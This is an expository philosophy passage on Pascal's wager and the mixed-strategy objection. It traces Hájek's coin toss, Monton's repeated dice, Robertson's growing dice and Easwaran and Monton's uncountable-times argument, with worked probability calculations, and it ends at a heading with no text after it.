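# Easwaran and Monton on mixed strategies, uncountable times and Pascal's wager

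## Pascal's wager and the coin-toss objection, 1983 to 2003

Pascal's wager is an argument that a rational person should believe in God because belief is the best bet. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician and philosopher, left it among the unfinished notes that became the *Pensées*. Unlike the traditional proofs, it offers no evidence that God exists. Pascal grants that reason cannot settle the question and argues from what a person stands to gain, an eternity of happiness for a finite stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking, who called the argument "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory", the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

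Pascal's notes contain several arguments of this kind. In the famous one, the reward for belief is infinite, so even a small chance of it outweighs anything finite. In the 1980s critics noticed that the same reasoning applies to things other than belief. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe has a chance at the infinite reward, and so does someone who plans to start believing in 50 years. If all these chances are equally good, Pascal's argument gives nobody a reason to believe now.

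### The wager as a decision problem

Decision theorists assign each possible outcome a utility, a number measuring how much the agent values it, and each possible state of the world a probability, which here means the agent's degree of confidence in it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a bet might pay $10 if a fair coin lands heads and cost $1 if it lands tails. For someone who counts each dollar as one unit of utility, the bet's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so according to the theory, the agent should accept the bet.

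In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2003) reconstructs Pascal's argument from three premises. First, rationality requires a person to give God's existence some positive probability, p. Second, the possible outcomes have the utilities in the table below, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite numbers. Third, rationality requires a person to choose the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

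| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₂ |
| Wager against God | f₁ | f₃ |

Wagering for God means taking up belief, or a way of life meant to produce it, and keeping to it until death. Brief or intermittent belief would not earn the reward. The definition covers people who cannot believe at will, whom Pascal advised to cultivate belief. Anyone who has not started on this course is, for now, wagering against God. Some readers take f₁ to be damnation and set it to −∞. Hájek keeps it finite, citing Pascal's remark that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect.

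Mathematicians add ∞ to the real numbers as something greater than all of them, and they extend the rules of arithmetic to cover it. Bartha (2007) sets out these rules in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*. For any real number r, ∞ + r = ∞, and for any positive r, r × ∞ = ∞. By convention 0 × ∞ = 0, and ∞ − ∞ is undefined. The addition rule fits Pascal's own view that "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it". Both the wager and the objection to it depend on the multiplication rule. Half of ∞ is ∞, and so is a millionth of ∞, so multiplying ∞ by a positive probability gives ∞ however small the probability is.

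Suppose that p = 0.1. Then:

Expected utility of wagering for God = 0.1 × ∞ + 0.9 × f₂ = ∞

Expected utility of wagering against God = 0.1 × f₁ + 0.9 × f₃, which is finite

Even if an unbeliever's life is very pleasant, with f₁ and f₃ both at a million and f₂ at zero, wagering against God is worth a million and wagering for God is still worth ∞. The ranking would be the same if the probability of God's existence were one in a billion. It changes only if p = 0, because the comparison is then between f₂ and f₃, and the premises don't determine which is larger. Pascal can therefore address everyone except the strict atheist without arguing about how probable God's existence is.

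### Coins, dice and lottery tickets

The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey had already described the trouble with this insensitivity to odds in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). In a passage that Hájek quotes, Jeffrey imagines two acts, one giving a 0.99 chance of heaven and the other a 0.01 chance, with every other consequence finite. An agent plainly would and should prefer the 0.99 chance. But 0.99 × ∞ and 0.01 × ∞ are both ∞, so the theory ranks the two acts equally, at the top.

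Jeffrey was discussing infinite utility itself, and thought it had no place in the standard theory. Hájek and Jackson explain the technical reason in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. The standard theory includes a continuity axiom, which says that if you prefer A to B and B to C, there must be some gamble between A and C that you find exactly as good as B. If A is salvation, B is one dollar and C is nothing, any positive chance of salvation, however small, is better than the dollar, and a zero chance is worse, so no gamble is exactly as good as the dollar.

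Hájek lets Pascal have his infinite utility and turns the same arithmetic on the conclusion. Toss a fair coin, he proposes, and wager for God if it lands heads and against God if it lands tails. With p = 0.1 the expected utility of this policy is

½ × ∞ + ½ × (0.1 × f₁ + 0.9 × f₃) = ∞

which is exactly what outright belief offers. Decision theorists call such a policy a mixed strategy, because it lets a chance device choose between the "pure" acts in the table. The device need not be a coin. If q is the chance that it leads one to wager for God, the expected utility is q × ∞ plus something finite, and that is ∞ for every q above zero.

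| Policy | Chance of wagering for God | Chance of the infinite reward (p = 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | 1 | 0.1 | ∞ |
| Wager for God if a coin lands heads | 1/2 | 0.05 | ∞ |
| Wager for God if a six-sided die lands 6 | 1/6 | about 0.017 | ∞ |
| Wager for God if one lottery ticket in a million wins | 1/1,000,000 | 0.0000001 | ∞ |
| Wager against God outright | 0 | 0 | finite |

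If the reward were a million units instead of ∞, the first four policies would have expected utilities of roughly 100,000, 50,000, 16,667 and 0.1, leaving aside the finite terms, and the lottery ticket would clearly be no substitute for belief. With an infinite reward, all four expected utilities are infinite. Hájek extends the example even to someone who resolves to wager for God only if they see a meteor quantum-tunnel through a mountain. That person's expected utility is still infinite.

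Hájek concludes that the argument is invalid, meaning that its premises could all be true and its conclusion false. In his formulation, the third premise requires choosing the act of maximum expected utility "when there is one", and here infinitely many policies share the maximum. This was a new kind of objection, since most critics had attacked the premises by defending a zero probability for God, adding rival gods to the table or rejecting infinite utility. Several of them, Hacking most emphatically, had conceded that the conclusion followed from the premises. One could add a rule that breaks ties in favour of the higher probability, but Hájek answers that Pascal states no such rule, and he then constructs valid versions of the argument himself.

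### Are the mixed strategies just extra rows?

A defender might protest that Hájek has changed the problem. Pascal's table has two rows, and a coin toss adds a third, which seems to dispute the table rather than expose a gap in the reasoning. Hájek replies in a note that decision theorists ordinarily list only the pure acts. The entries for those acts already fix the expected utilities of the mixed strategies, so the mixed strategies don't need rows of their own. Nobody could list them all anyway, because there is one for every probability between 0 and 1. These are uncountable, so no list of first, second, third and so on could include every one.

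The practice he describes is familiar from games. A table for rock, paper, scissors has three rows for each player, and no one thinks the table is defective just because the best way to play is at random. Graham Oppy (2018), in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, nevertheless prefers the other diagnosis, that the coin toss shows Pascal's table rests on a false assumption that only two courses of action need considering. Hájek allows that the choice between these diagnoses may not matter much, and he is right that Pascal's argument fails either way, since an argument with a false premise supports its conclusion no better than an invalid one.

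### When every act is a gamble on belief

Antony Duff had made a broader point in a 1986 article, one that applies even to people who don't deliberately hand their decision to a chance device. Duff wrote that "no course of action can make it absolutely certain" that he would not come to believe in God, and therefore every course of action has infinite expected value. He thought this might seem to reduce the wager to absurdity, or might suggest that something is wrong with trying to capture infinity in probabilities at all. Oppy, in *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, concludes from Duff's point that the wager gives no guidance about what to do now, since anything one does might begin a chain of events that ends in belief.

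Hájek adopts the argument and supplies examples. He suggests having a beer if you don't want to think about the wager. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that you will still end up wagering for God. If the probability p that God exists is 0.1, your chance of the infinite reward is one in 100,000, so having the beer has infinite expected utility. Devil worship does too, as long as there is some chance that it won't keep you from God. These examples assume that a late convert receives the full reward. Hájek presumes that Pascal would agree, so long as the new belief lasts until death.

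Two objections are easily confused here. The narrow one is that deliberate randomizing has the same expected utility as belief. The broad one extends this to every act, because every act leaves some chance of ending up a believer. Hájek moves from the narrow objection to the broad one within a page. Bartha groups Jeffrey, Duff and Hájek under a single "invalidity objection", though he adds that Hájek "goes further".

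If only the narrow objection succeeds, part of Pascal's conclusion survives. Hájek and Jackson point out that wagering against God outright still has finite expected utility, so a rational person must give belief at least a small chance, such as a lottery ticket's chance of winning. If the broad objection succeeds, even this requirement fails, because no one can be sure of carrying out a refusal. Every choice of any kind then has the same expected utility, and decision theory gives no reason to prefer one to another. Hájek treats that result as a reductio either of decision theory or of infinite utilities understood in this naive way.

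His defence against the complaint about extra rows also works better for the coin than for the beer. Someone who goes for a drink has not handed a decision to a chance device, and textbook theory does not treat every ordinary act as a mixture of two others. To read the beer that way, one must suppose that the table's bottom row describes an act no real person can be certain of performing. Oppy's verdict that the table misdescribes the options seems at least as natural in the beer case.

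The broad objection also depends on the agent's state of mind. Hájek's one correction to Duff is that the probabilities belong to a particular person, who might give zero probability to ever coming to believe. To rule this out for rational people, Hájek appeals to regularity, the principle that one should give probability 0 only to contradictions and probability 1 only to logical truths. Philosophers have offered several reasons for accepting it. One is that the usual rules for revising beliefs never raise a probability from zero, so someone who gives zero probability to something possible can never correct the mistake. Another is that such a person should find some bad bets acceptable. If you give rain no chance, for example, you should see nothing wrong with agreeing to pay $100 if it rains and receive nothing if it stays dry, even though you could only lose money.

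Becoming a believer is not a contradiction, so by regularity everyone must give it some positive probability, whatever they are doing. Hájek observes that Pascal could hardly object to this principle, because it would also support his first premise, that God's existence has a positive probability.

Regularity is a disputed principle. Hájek and Jackson note that, in the standard mathematics of probability, the chance that a radium atom decays at exactly noon is 0, yet it could decay then. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran argued in 2014 that rationality does not require regularity. Hájek's case does not depend on it, and he calls his appeal to it "overkill". The coin toss had already shown that the argument is invalid, without assuming anything about anyone's chance of drifting into belief. Even the broad objection requires only that a person actually gives, for whatever reason, some positive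 probability to becoming a believer by a route other than Pascal's, as most unbelievers who have heard of a late conversion probably do.

An unbeliever might, however, be certain of never believing except by choosing to. For this person, the beer has finite expected utility and the coin toss has infinite expected utility, so only the narrow objection is available. Bradley Monton (2011) addresses a defence of Pascal to such people in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*. He concedes that the defence gives no incentive to try to believe to anyone who might come to believe without trying. He argues against the coin-toss objection, focusing on what a rational person should do after the coin lands tails, a case that Hájek had dealt with in a note.

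## Monton's repeated dice rolls and the case of delayed belief, 2011

Monton accepts Hájek's arithmetic and finds nothing technically wrong with choosing a mixed strategy. But after a losing roll, the person is still an unbeliever and still has a choice to make.

### Rolling again after a loss

Suppose you roll a six-sided die, having resolved to wager for God if it lands 1 and to remain an unbeliever otherwise. The die lands 4. This new evidence lowers the chance that this roll would lead you to wager for God from 1/6 to 0. The plan now leaves only continued unbelief, which has finite expected utility.

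After a losing roll, God's existence is as probable as before, the reward is the same and the die can still be rolled. Monton argues that if these facts made it rational to roll once, they make it rational to roll again after every loss, which turns the mixed strategy into a repeated mixed strategy.

The chance of losing k times in a row with a six-sided die is (5/6)ᵏ, so the chance of rolling at least one 1 in k attempts is 1 − (5/6)ᵏ.

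| Rolls (k) | Chance of still being an unbeliever | Chance of having rolled a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 83.8% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| 50 | 0.011% | 99.989% |

For a die with n sides, the probability of rolling a 1 within k rolls is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ, which also approaches 1 as k grows. Someone who never stops rolling will therefore, with probability 1, roll a 1 after finitely many attempts, although an endless run of losses is conceivable. The die must have finitely many sides, since otherwise a roll would have no positive chance of leading to belief and so no infinite expected utility. The result also assumes the same die each time, whereas a 2012 reply uses dice with more sides on each successive roll.

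A large die makes the process slow. With a million sides, the average wait is a million rolls, which takes about 12 days at one roll a second and more than 2,700 years at one roll a day. Monton answers that the rolls could in principle take as little time as you like, because even the shortest interval contains infinitely many instants. He admits that perhaps nobody can roll that fast. But he says you can see where the process would end, so it is pragmatically rational to stop rolling and believe in God now.

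That last step goes beyond the comparison of expected utilities. After each loss you can wager for God outright, roll again, or put the die away and remain an unbeliever. The first two options have infinite expected utility and the third, on Monton's assumptions, has finite expected utility, so Pascal's premises rule out only the third. Hájek's formal point therefore still holds, because the premises never require you to wager for God outright. But they also never permit you to settle into unbelief, even if you chose a large die in the hope of avoiding belief altogether.

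### The raffle ticket and Hájek's note

Hájek had anticipated the argument. In a note he asks whether a losing toss puts you back where you started, so that you should now wager for God outright, and he gives two reasons for saying no. One is that a good strategy need not have the best consequences, just as fire insurance is a sensible purchase even if your house never burns down. This answers someone who regrets having tossed the coin, but it doesn't tell them what to do next. If anything, the comparison favours Monton, because a homeowner whose house has survived the year has the same reasons to renew the policy as they had to buy it.

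Hájek gives more weight to his other reason, that after a losing toss "your expectation does not change" and remains infinite "whatever you do next". Monton thinks this is a mistake (he cites the remark as note 11, but it is note 13 in the printed article). He imagines a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of winning $500 in a drawing next Monday. Its expected value is $50 today and $0 after it loses on Monday. In the same way, a plan that had infinite expected utility before the roll need not have it afterwards.

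Monton is right about the raffle ticket, but his example covers only the gamble you have already lost, while Hájek's remark concerns whatever you do next. Hájek's broad objection is that every act leaves some chance of ending up a believer, so even going for a beer after the losing roll has infinite expected utility. You are then like someone who has lost Monday's drawing but already holds a ticket for another one.

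If you can come to believe only by choosing to, continued unbelief gives you no chance at the infinite reward, so its expected utility is finite, as Monton says. He and Hájek are describing people in different situations, and Monton nearly says so when he concedes, in the last of three caveats, that his argument does not answer the broad objection. His verdict that Hájek is mistaken is too strong for anyone who thinks they might come to believe without choosing to.

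The note also causes a difficulty for Hájek. He attaches it to his statement that the coin toss alone is enough to show the argument invalid, without the broad objection, but his second reason works only if the broad objection is correct. His own calculation for the coin toss uses a finite value for tails, and in their later chapter Hájek and Jackson describe the expected utility after tails as "finite at that point". If the coin-toss objection is to stand without the broad one, a person who gets tails is back where they started, and Monton can fairly ask why they should not toss again.

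### People who cannot believe at will

Monton limits his defence to people who can believe in God at will. Pascal knew that many of his readers could not, and his imaginary opponent describes himself as "so made that I cannot believe". Suppose such a person can only try to believe, and that trying would succeed with probability 0.3, while someone who doesn't try has a 0.01 chance of coming to believe anyway. With p = 0.1, the chance of the infinite reward is 0.03 for someone who tries and 0.001 for someone who doesn't, so both options have infinite expected utility.

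For these people, trying to believe is itself a kind of mixed strategy. Someone who tries and fails is much like someone who has rolled a 4, and Monton's reasoning seems to imply that they should try again. If each year's effort had an independent 20% chance of success, they would have about an 89% chance of believing within ten years. But Monton's final step is to tell the dice roller to skip the remaining rolls and believe now, which a person who can't believe at will is unable to do. The most he could recommend to them is that they keep trying, and only if they had no chance of believing without effort.

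The number of people this affects depends on what God rewards. Hájek and Jackson distinguish wagering by believing from an "acceptance wager", which means acting as if God exists or making a religious commitment. People can decide to pray or go to Mass much more easily than they can decide to believe. If commitment is enough for the reward, Monton's argument applies to many more people, though still not to anyone who might become committed without ever deciding to.

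### Believing in 50 years

In another caveat, Monton puts forward an objection to the wager that he had not seen in the literature. Instead of rolling a die, you decide now to remain an unbeliever for the next 50 years and to believe in God from then on. You may well die first. Suppose your chance of living another 50 years is 60%, and that you are sure to carry out the plan if you do. With p = 0.1:

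Chance of the infinite reward = 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

Expected utility of the delayed strategy = 0.06 × ∞ + something finite = ∞

Wagering for God today gives a better chance of the reward, 0.1, but the same expected utility as waiting. If you think you are only 50% likely to go through with the plan, the chance falls to 0.03, but the expected utility is still infinite. The date can be as distant as you like, provided you have some chance of living to see it.

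The calculation works only if a late convert receives the full reward, as Hájek had already presumed in his third note. But by Hájek's definition, the delayed strategy begins with 50 years of wagering against God, the option to which Pascal's table assigns only finite utilities. The table fits only a person who chooses once and for all. Hájek makes a similar point about believers who might lose their faith, and he classes it as an objection to Pascal's second premise, which contains the table. The delayed strategy could be classed the same way.

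Monton's argument about dice does not carry over to this case, as he acknowledges. It depended on a losing result, which reduced the plan's expected utility from infinite to finite while the person could still choose again. No such result arrives during the 50 years. If anything, each year you survive makes you more likely to reach the date. After 30 years, your chance of reaching it might have risen from 60% to 75%, and your chance of the reward from 6% to 7.5%. Only your death would ruin the plan, and then you would have no further decision to make.

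The objection also applies to the people Monton set out to reach. They will believe only by choosing to, so they can't rely on drifting into belief. But they can plan to choose it later, and they have more reason than most to expect the plan to work.

Delay is also a problem for the dice argument. After a losing roll, you might resolve to roll again in 50 years. Your chance of the infinite reward would be 0.1 × 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.01, so this resolution has infinite expected utility, just as rolling again at once does. Monton shows that a person with no other way to come to believe can't rationally give up gambling on belief. To conclude that this person should believe now, he also needs the next roll to come soon, and a comparison of expected utilities doesn't require that.

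### What happens when someone keeps postponing

When the 50 years are over, believing immediately has infinite expected utility, and so does postponing again, as long as there is some chance of living to the new date. The reason for the first delay therefore seems to justify a second.

Shorter delays make the result easier to see. Someone with a 99% chance of surviving each year might resolve every New Year's Day to start believing on the next one. If they expect to keep the resolution, it gives them a 0.099 chance of the reward and an infinite expected utility. They do this for 60 years and die an unbeliever. A neighbour rolls a six-sided die on each of the same 60 days, intending to believe if it lands 1. The neighbour's chance of becoming a believer is 1 − (5/6)⁶⁰, or about 99.998%.

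Repeated rolling therefore leads to belief, while repeated postponement leads away from it. Each roll has a fixed chance of ending the process in belief, and these chances accumulate. Postponing only returns the person to the same choice a year later. Yet every one of these decisions has the same expected utility, ∞, so comparing their expected utilities does not reveal this difference.

The contrast makes Monton's final step harder to defend as a general rule. He advises the dice roller to immediately adopt the result that the process can be expected to reach. Repeated postponement can be expected to end in lifelong unbelief, so by the same reasoning the postponer should settle for unbelief now, which has finite expected utility. Monton would have to explain why the dice roller should adopt the expected result but the postponer should avoid it.

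A dynamic choice problem is a series of choices that each look sensible but together serve a person badly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes several that involve infinity, including one close to the postponer's problem. Donald Trump is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. He accepts. As he is leaving Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he accepts again. Each offer looks like a good bargain, but because he keeps accepting, he spends eternity in Hell.

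Their first diagnosis is that Trump judges each offer without asking which later offers he will accept. The postponer can make the same mistake. Someone who is certain that they will always postpone has no chance of believing on the date they have set. If they also have no other route to belief, their resolution has finite expected utility and Pascal's argument applies to them in full. To benefit from delay, a person must give some positive probability to keeping the resolution. It isn't unreasonable to expect this of oneself, since believing and postponing again will have equal expected utility when the date comes.

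A postponer with a small chance of keeping the resolution each year could eventually become a believer, unlike one who is certain to postpone every time. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with observing that even a tiny independent chance of choosing differently, repeated without end, makes it practically certain that one eventually will. Someone with an independent 1% chance of keeping the resolution each New Year's Day is in effect rolling a 100-sided die every year, and has about a 45% chance of becoming a believer within 60 years.

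Another of their cases involves ties like the postponer's. Fred must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and he wins a large prize only if he says "1" on infinitely many of them. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he always says "0". Arntzenius and colleagues judge that Fred was irrational if he could have formed an intention at the start that made winning more likely, and that otherwise none of his decisions was irrational. More generally, they hold that rational people who can't bind themselves to a plan may do badly as a result, without being irrational.

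Their puzzles need infinitely many decisions, but the New Year's case needs only 60 because the prize itself is infinite. The lesson is otherwise the same. A person who could bind themselves today to believe in 50 years would have a delayed strategy that no later postponement could undo. Without that power, they might postpone until death and, on this view, never make an irrational choice. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the underlying claim that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves. If he is right, the postponer's fate counts against the rule of maximizing expected utility, at least when utilities are infinite. Neither view helps Pascal, whose argument relies on that rule and works only if the rule makes postponing irrational.

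## Robertson's growing dice and the uncountable-times proof, 2012

Monton's dice roller uses the same die after every loss, so the roller eventually comes to believe with probability 1. Pascal's premises don't require this. A 4-sided die and a 9-sided die each give some chance of belief, so rolling either has infinite expected utility, and someone who loses with the smaller die may continue with the larger one. Steven Robertson (2012) uses this point to argue against Monton in *Some mixed strategies can evade Pascal's Wager*. In the abstract on PhilArchive, he offers three mixed strategies that he thinks a rational person could follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one in which the number of sides on the dice increases.

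### A larger die after every loss

Robertson's roller begins with a 4-sided die and wagers for God if it lands 1. After a loss they roll a 9-sided die, then a 16-sided one, and in general a die with (n + 1)² sides on roll n. The chance of losing roll n is

1 − 1/(n + 1)² = n(n + 2)/(n + 1)²

If the rolls are independent, the chance of losing all of the first N is the product of these fractions. It splits into two products in which almost everything cancels:

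(1/2 × 2/3 × … × N/(N + 1)) × (3/2 × 4/3 × … × (N + 2)/(N + 1)) = 1/(N + 1) × (N + 2)/2

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of belief within N rolls, N/(2(N + 1)). The table compares it with the chance for someone who rolls a 4-sided die every time.

| Rolls (N) | Sides on the latest die | Chance of belief, growing dice | Chance of belief, 4-sided die each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 25% |
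| 2 | 9 | 33.3% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 121 | 45.5% | 94.4% |
| 100 | 10,201 | 49.5% | over 99.99% |

As N grows, the chance of belief approaches 1/2 without reaching it. A person who rolled forever would have a 1/2 chance of never believing.

After each loss, this person gambles on belief again, as Monton says a rational person must, and each new gamble has infinite expected utility. After 98 losses, for example, they are about to roll a die with 10,000 sides and have only a 1% chance of ever becoming a believer, but 1% of ∞ is still ∞.

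An unbeliever who finds an even chance of belief too risky can lower it by starting with a larger die. If the first die has k² sides, the second (k + 1)² and so on, the same cancellation gives a chance of N/(k(k + N − 1)) of believing within N rolls, which approaches 1/k as N grows. With k = 100, the first die has 10,000 sides and the chance of ever believing is 1%.

Monton could insist that the roller keep to the smaller die because it gives a better chance of the reward. But a rule that favours the better chance among options of equal expected utility would also favour believing outright over rolling any die. That rule would establish Pascal's conclusion directly, making Monton's argument about repeated rolling unnecessary.

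Robertson's dice also undermine Monton's advice to skip the rolling and "embrace the result that one fully expects to eventually get", because with k = 100 one should expect to remain an unbeliever for life.

### How fast the chances must shrink

Growing dice do not always serve Robertson's purpose. Suppose the first die has two sides and each later die has one more side than the last. The chance of losing the first N rolls is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × N/(N + 1), which equals 1/(N + 1). After 99 rolls the chance of unbelief is only 1%, and it falls towards zero with further rolls. Robertson needs the chance of belief on each roll to shrink faster than this.

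Suppose successive independent rolls lead to belief with chances q₁, q₂, q₃, …, each above 0 and below 1. There is a positive chance that no roll leads to belief exactly when the sum q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … is finite.

Suppose first that the sum is finite. Then from some roll onwards, the remaining chances add up to less than 1/2. The chance of winning at least one of those later rolls is at most that sum, so the person has a better than even chance of losing them all. Only finitely many rolls come before them, and the person has a positive chance of losing each. Multiplying these chances together gives a positive chance of losing every roll.

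Now suppose that the sum is infinite. For any q, 1 − q is at most e^(−q), where e is the constant 2.718…. The chance of losing the first N rolls is therefore at most e^(−(q₁ + … + q_N)), which approaches 0 as the sum in the exponent grows without limit.

For Robertson's dice the sum is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, or about 0.645. For a six-sided die rolled repeatedly it is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 + …, which is infinite. For the dice that gain one side at a time it is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is also infinite, although its terms shrink towards zero.

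### Every roll within a minute

Kenny Easwaran and Monton replied later in 2012, in *Mixed strategies, uncountable times, and Pascal's Wager*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they first point out that Robertson's whole series of rolls can fit into any period of time, however short. If the first roll takes 30 seconds and each later roll takes half as long as the one before, all the rolls are over within a minute. Philosophers call this a supertask, meaning that infinitely many actions are completed in a finite time.

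Half of the people who tried this would still be unbelievers when the minute was up. They would have no rolls left in Robertson's series, so their expected utility would be finite unless they might come to believe in some other way. They would face Pascal's choice again, and by Monton's reasoning they should roll again.

Rolling faster isn't enough to defeat Robertson's argument, because the roller can follow one infinite series with another. Suppose the first minute's series begins with a 16-sided die. Since 16 is 4², the chance that the series leads to belief is 1/4. The next minute's series begins with an 81-sided die and has a chance of 1/9, the one after that has a chance of 1/16, and so on. Each series has the same chance of leading to belief as the corresponding single roll of the original growing dice. So even after infinitely many minutes, with infinitely many rolls in each, the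 person has a 1/2 chance of remaining an unbeliever.

The same trick works for any countable set of rolls. The rolls can be put in a list, with a 100²-sided die for the first, a 101²-sided die for the second, and so on. The list need not follow the order in time, because reordering the factors does not change their product. The chance of belief is again 1%. Easwaran and Monton need uncountably many rolls to guarantee belief.

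### Why uncountably many rolls lead to belief

Monton's original argument needed only infinitely many instants in each interval, but the reply to Robertson requires uncountably many. Easwaran and Monton prove that a person who uses a mixed strategy at each of uncountably many times, with a positive chance of wagering for God at each, will with probability 1 wager for God at one of those times. The dice may be any size and may differ from one instant to the next.

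The proof can be reconstructed in three steps:

1. Sort the rolls by their chances of leading to belief. Put those with a chance above 1/2 in one group, those with a chance above 1/3 in another, those above 1/4 in another, and so on. A roll may belong to many groups, and every roll belongs to at least one, because any positive number is greater than 1/m for some whole number m.
2. If every group were finite, one could list all the rolls by going through the groups in order, so the rolls would be countable. They are uncountable, so at least one group is infinite. For some m, then, infinitely many rolls each have a chance above 1/m.
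3. Choose any k rolls from that group. The chance of losing all k is less than (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. Losing every roll in the whole set includes losing these k, so it can be no more probable. As k grows, (1 − 1/m)ᵏ approaches 0, so the chance of losing every roll is 0.

If infinitely many of the dice have fewer than a million sides, for example, the chance of losing all of ten million rolls with such dice is less than 0.005%, and the chance of losing all of a hundred million is far smaller. Robertson avoids this result by using only finitely many dice below any given size, which is impossible with uncountably many dice.

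The third step multiplies the chances together, which requires the rolls to be independent. Without independence the conclusion can fail. If you toss a coin once at noon and look at it at every instant for the next minute, each look has a 1/2 chance of showing heads, but the chance of seeing heads at any point in that minute is also 1/2. Easwaran and Monton can reasonably exclude such cases, because someone who has already seen tails gains no new chance of belief by looking again.

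They also assume, as the Encyclopedia notes, that once you wager for God there is no going back.

### The idealized self

Easwaran and Monton concede that rolling a die uncountably many times is an idealization and surely not physically possible. But they hold that you should do now what an idealized version of yourself, able to make all the rolls, would eventually do. That person would end up wagering for God, so you should too.

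In Monton's original argument, the idealization mainly saves time, since a real person with a six-sided die is almost certain to become a believer within 50 rolls. With Robertson's dice, the real and the idealized person can expect opposite results. The idealized person becomes a believer with probability 1, but only by doing something no real person can do. A real person who starts with a 10,000-sided die and rolls once a day for 50 years makes 18,250 rolls and has about a 0.995% chance of becoming a believer. Rolling once a second for 50 years would still leave the chance below 1%.

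It isn't obvious that you should copy someone with greater powers. A chess beginner who copies a grandmaster's sacrifice will probably lose, because the move is good only for a player who can find the moves that follow. The comparison is imperfect, since people who can believe at will can adopt the idealized self's final position and keep it. But Pascal's premises give them no reason to do so, because a roll of Robertson's next die has the same expected utility as belief. Imitating an idealized self requires a further principle, which someone who accepts only Pascal's premises can reject.

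On page 684, Easwaran and Monton also acknowledge "a weakness of applying the notion of 'mixed strategies'" outside game theory, which it was designed for. Randomizing can keep an opponent in a game from predicting your move, but its purpose is less clear when only one person is choosing. Zollman's *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (2020) considers several justifications for choosing at random and concludes that the practice is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences.

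Infinite utility makes the difficulty worse. When utilities are finite, the expected utility of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of those of the acts it mixes. Tossing a coin between an act worth 10 and an act worth 2 is worth 6, so it would be better to choose the first act. The toss is as good as the best act only if both acts are equally good, and then you have no reason to disobey the result. In Pascal's problem, a toss between an act worth ∞ and an act of finite worth is worth ∞. The toss is as good as the better act beforehand, yet if the coin lands tails, you are supposed to perform the worse one. Monton's question about what to do after a loss arises from this feature. The weakness therefore affects the coin-toss objection as well as the reply to Robertson, since the critics brought mixed strategies into the wager.

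### Could an unbeliever make uncountably many rolls?

Robertson wrote before the theorem existed, but one can construct an answer for him, starting from the order of the rolls. In Monton's argument a person rolls, loses, reconsiders and rolls again, so every losing roll has a next one. The gap in time between a roll and the next contains an instant that is a fraction of a second, such as 1/3 or 17/50, after the start. The gaps don't overlap, so each contains a different fraction. One can list all the fractions, so the gaps are countable, and so are the rolls.

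This remains true if the person starts a new series whenever an old one runs out. However many series they start, the rolls are countable, and suitable dice can hold the chance of belief at 1%. Rolling again after every loss therefore never leads to the situation the theorem describes.

To make uncountably many rolls, a person must make some that have no next roll. Suppose they follow a different rule and roll at every instant after noon at which they are an unbeliever, using a six-sided die throughout. The first second contains infinitely many instants, so with probability 1 the die lands 1 during that second. The same is true of every shorter period starting at noon. However early a winning roll comes, there is an earlier one, so with probability 1 there is no first winning roll.

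But the person is supposed to stop at the first win. Any particular roll can convert them only if they have already lost infinitely many rolls of a six-sided die, which has probability 0. So with probability 1, no roll converts them. But then they roll at every instant and lose every time, which also has probability 0. The theorem is correct about the results of uncountably many dice, but this person could not roll them one after another and stop at the first win.

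Other schedules don't remove the difficulty. Each roll that a person has some positive chance of reaching as an unbeliever also has a positive chance of being the first win. Only one roll can be the first win, so these chances add up to at most 1. At most one can exceed 1/2, at most two can exceed 1/3, and so on, so there are only countably many such rolls. If those countably many rolls are enough to make belief certain, as with a six-sided die rolled once a second forever, the uncountably many other rolls are unnecessary. If they are not enough, as with Robertson's dice, anyone who loses them all is in the same position as the person who began just after noon.

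The idealized self could instead throw all the dice first, then look at them and believe in God if any shows a 1. This plan is coherent and leads to belief with probability 1. But it is a single decision with the same expected utility as a single coin toss, so Pascal's premises don't require anyone to choose it.

### Waiting between rolls

Someone who delays belief for 50 years also passes through uncountably many instants as an unbeliever, but the theorem does not apply to them because it requires a positive chance of belief at each of uncountably many times. If they will believe only by choosing to, and have resolved not to choose it before the 50 years are up, their chance of starting to believe is zero at each earlier instant and zero over the whole period.

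Pascal's premises also allow someone who loses a roll of Robertson's dice to wait until tomorrow before rolling again, because a plan to roll later has infinite expected utility, just as rolling at once does. They can therefore roll once a day for the rest of their life and never make the uncountably many rolls that the theorem requires.

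## Later objections and other ways to rank infinite prospects

Monton defends the wager by asking what a person should do after a losing roll, and Easwaran and Monton extend his defence to an idealized person who can make uncountably many rolls. In 2019 the philosopher Emil Badici argued that this kind of defence needs assumptions even more doubtful than those of the coin-toss objection it answers. Other philosophers answer the objection without repeated rolls, by denying that a coin toss is as good as outright belief even though both offer a chance of an infinite reward.

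### One decision for a whole series of rolls

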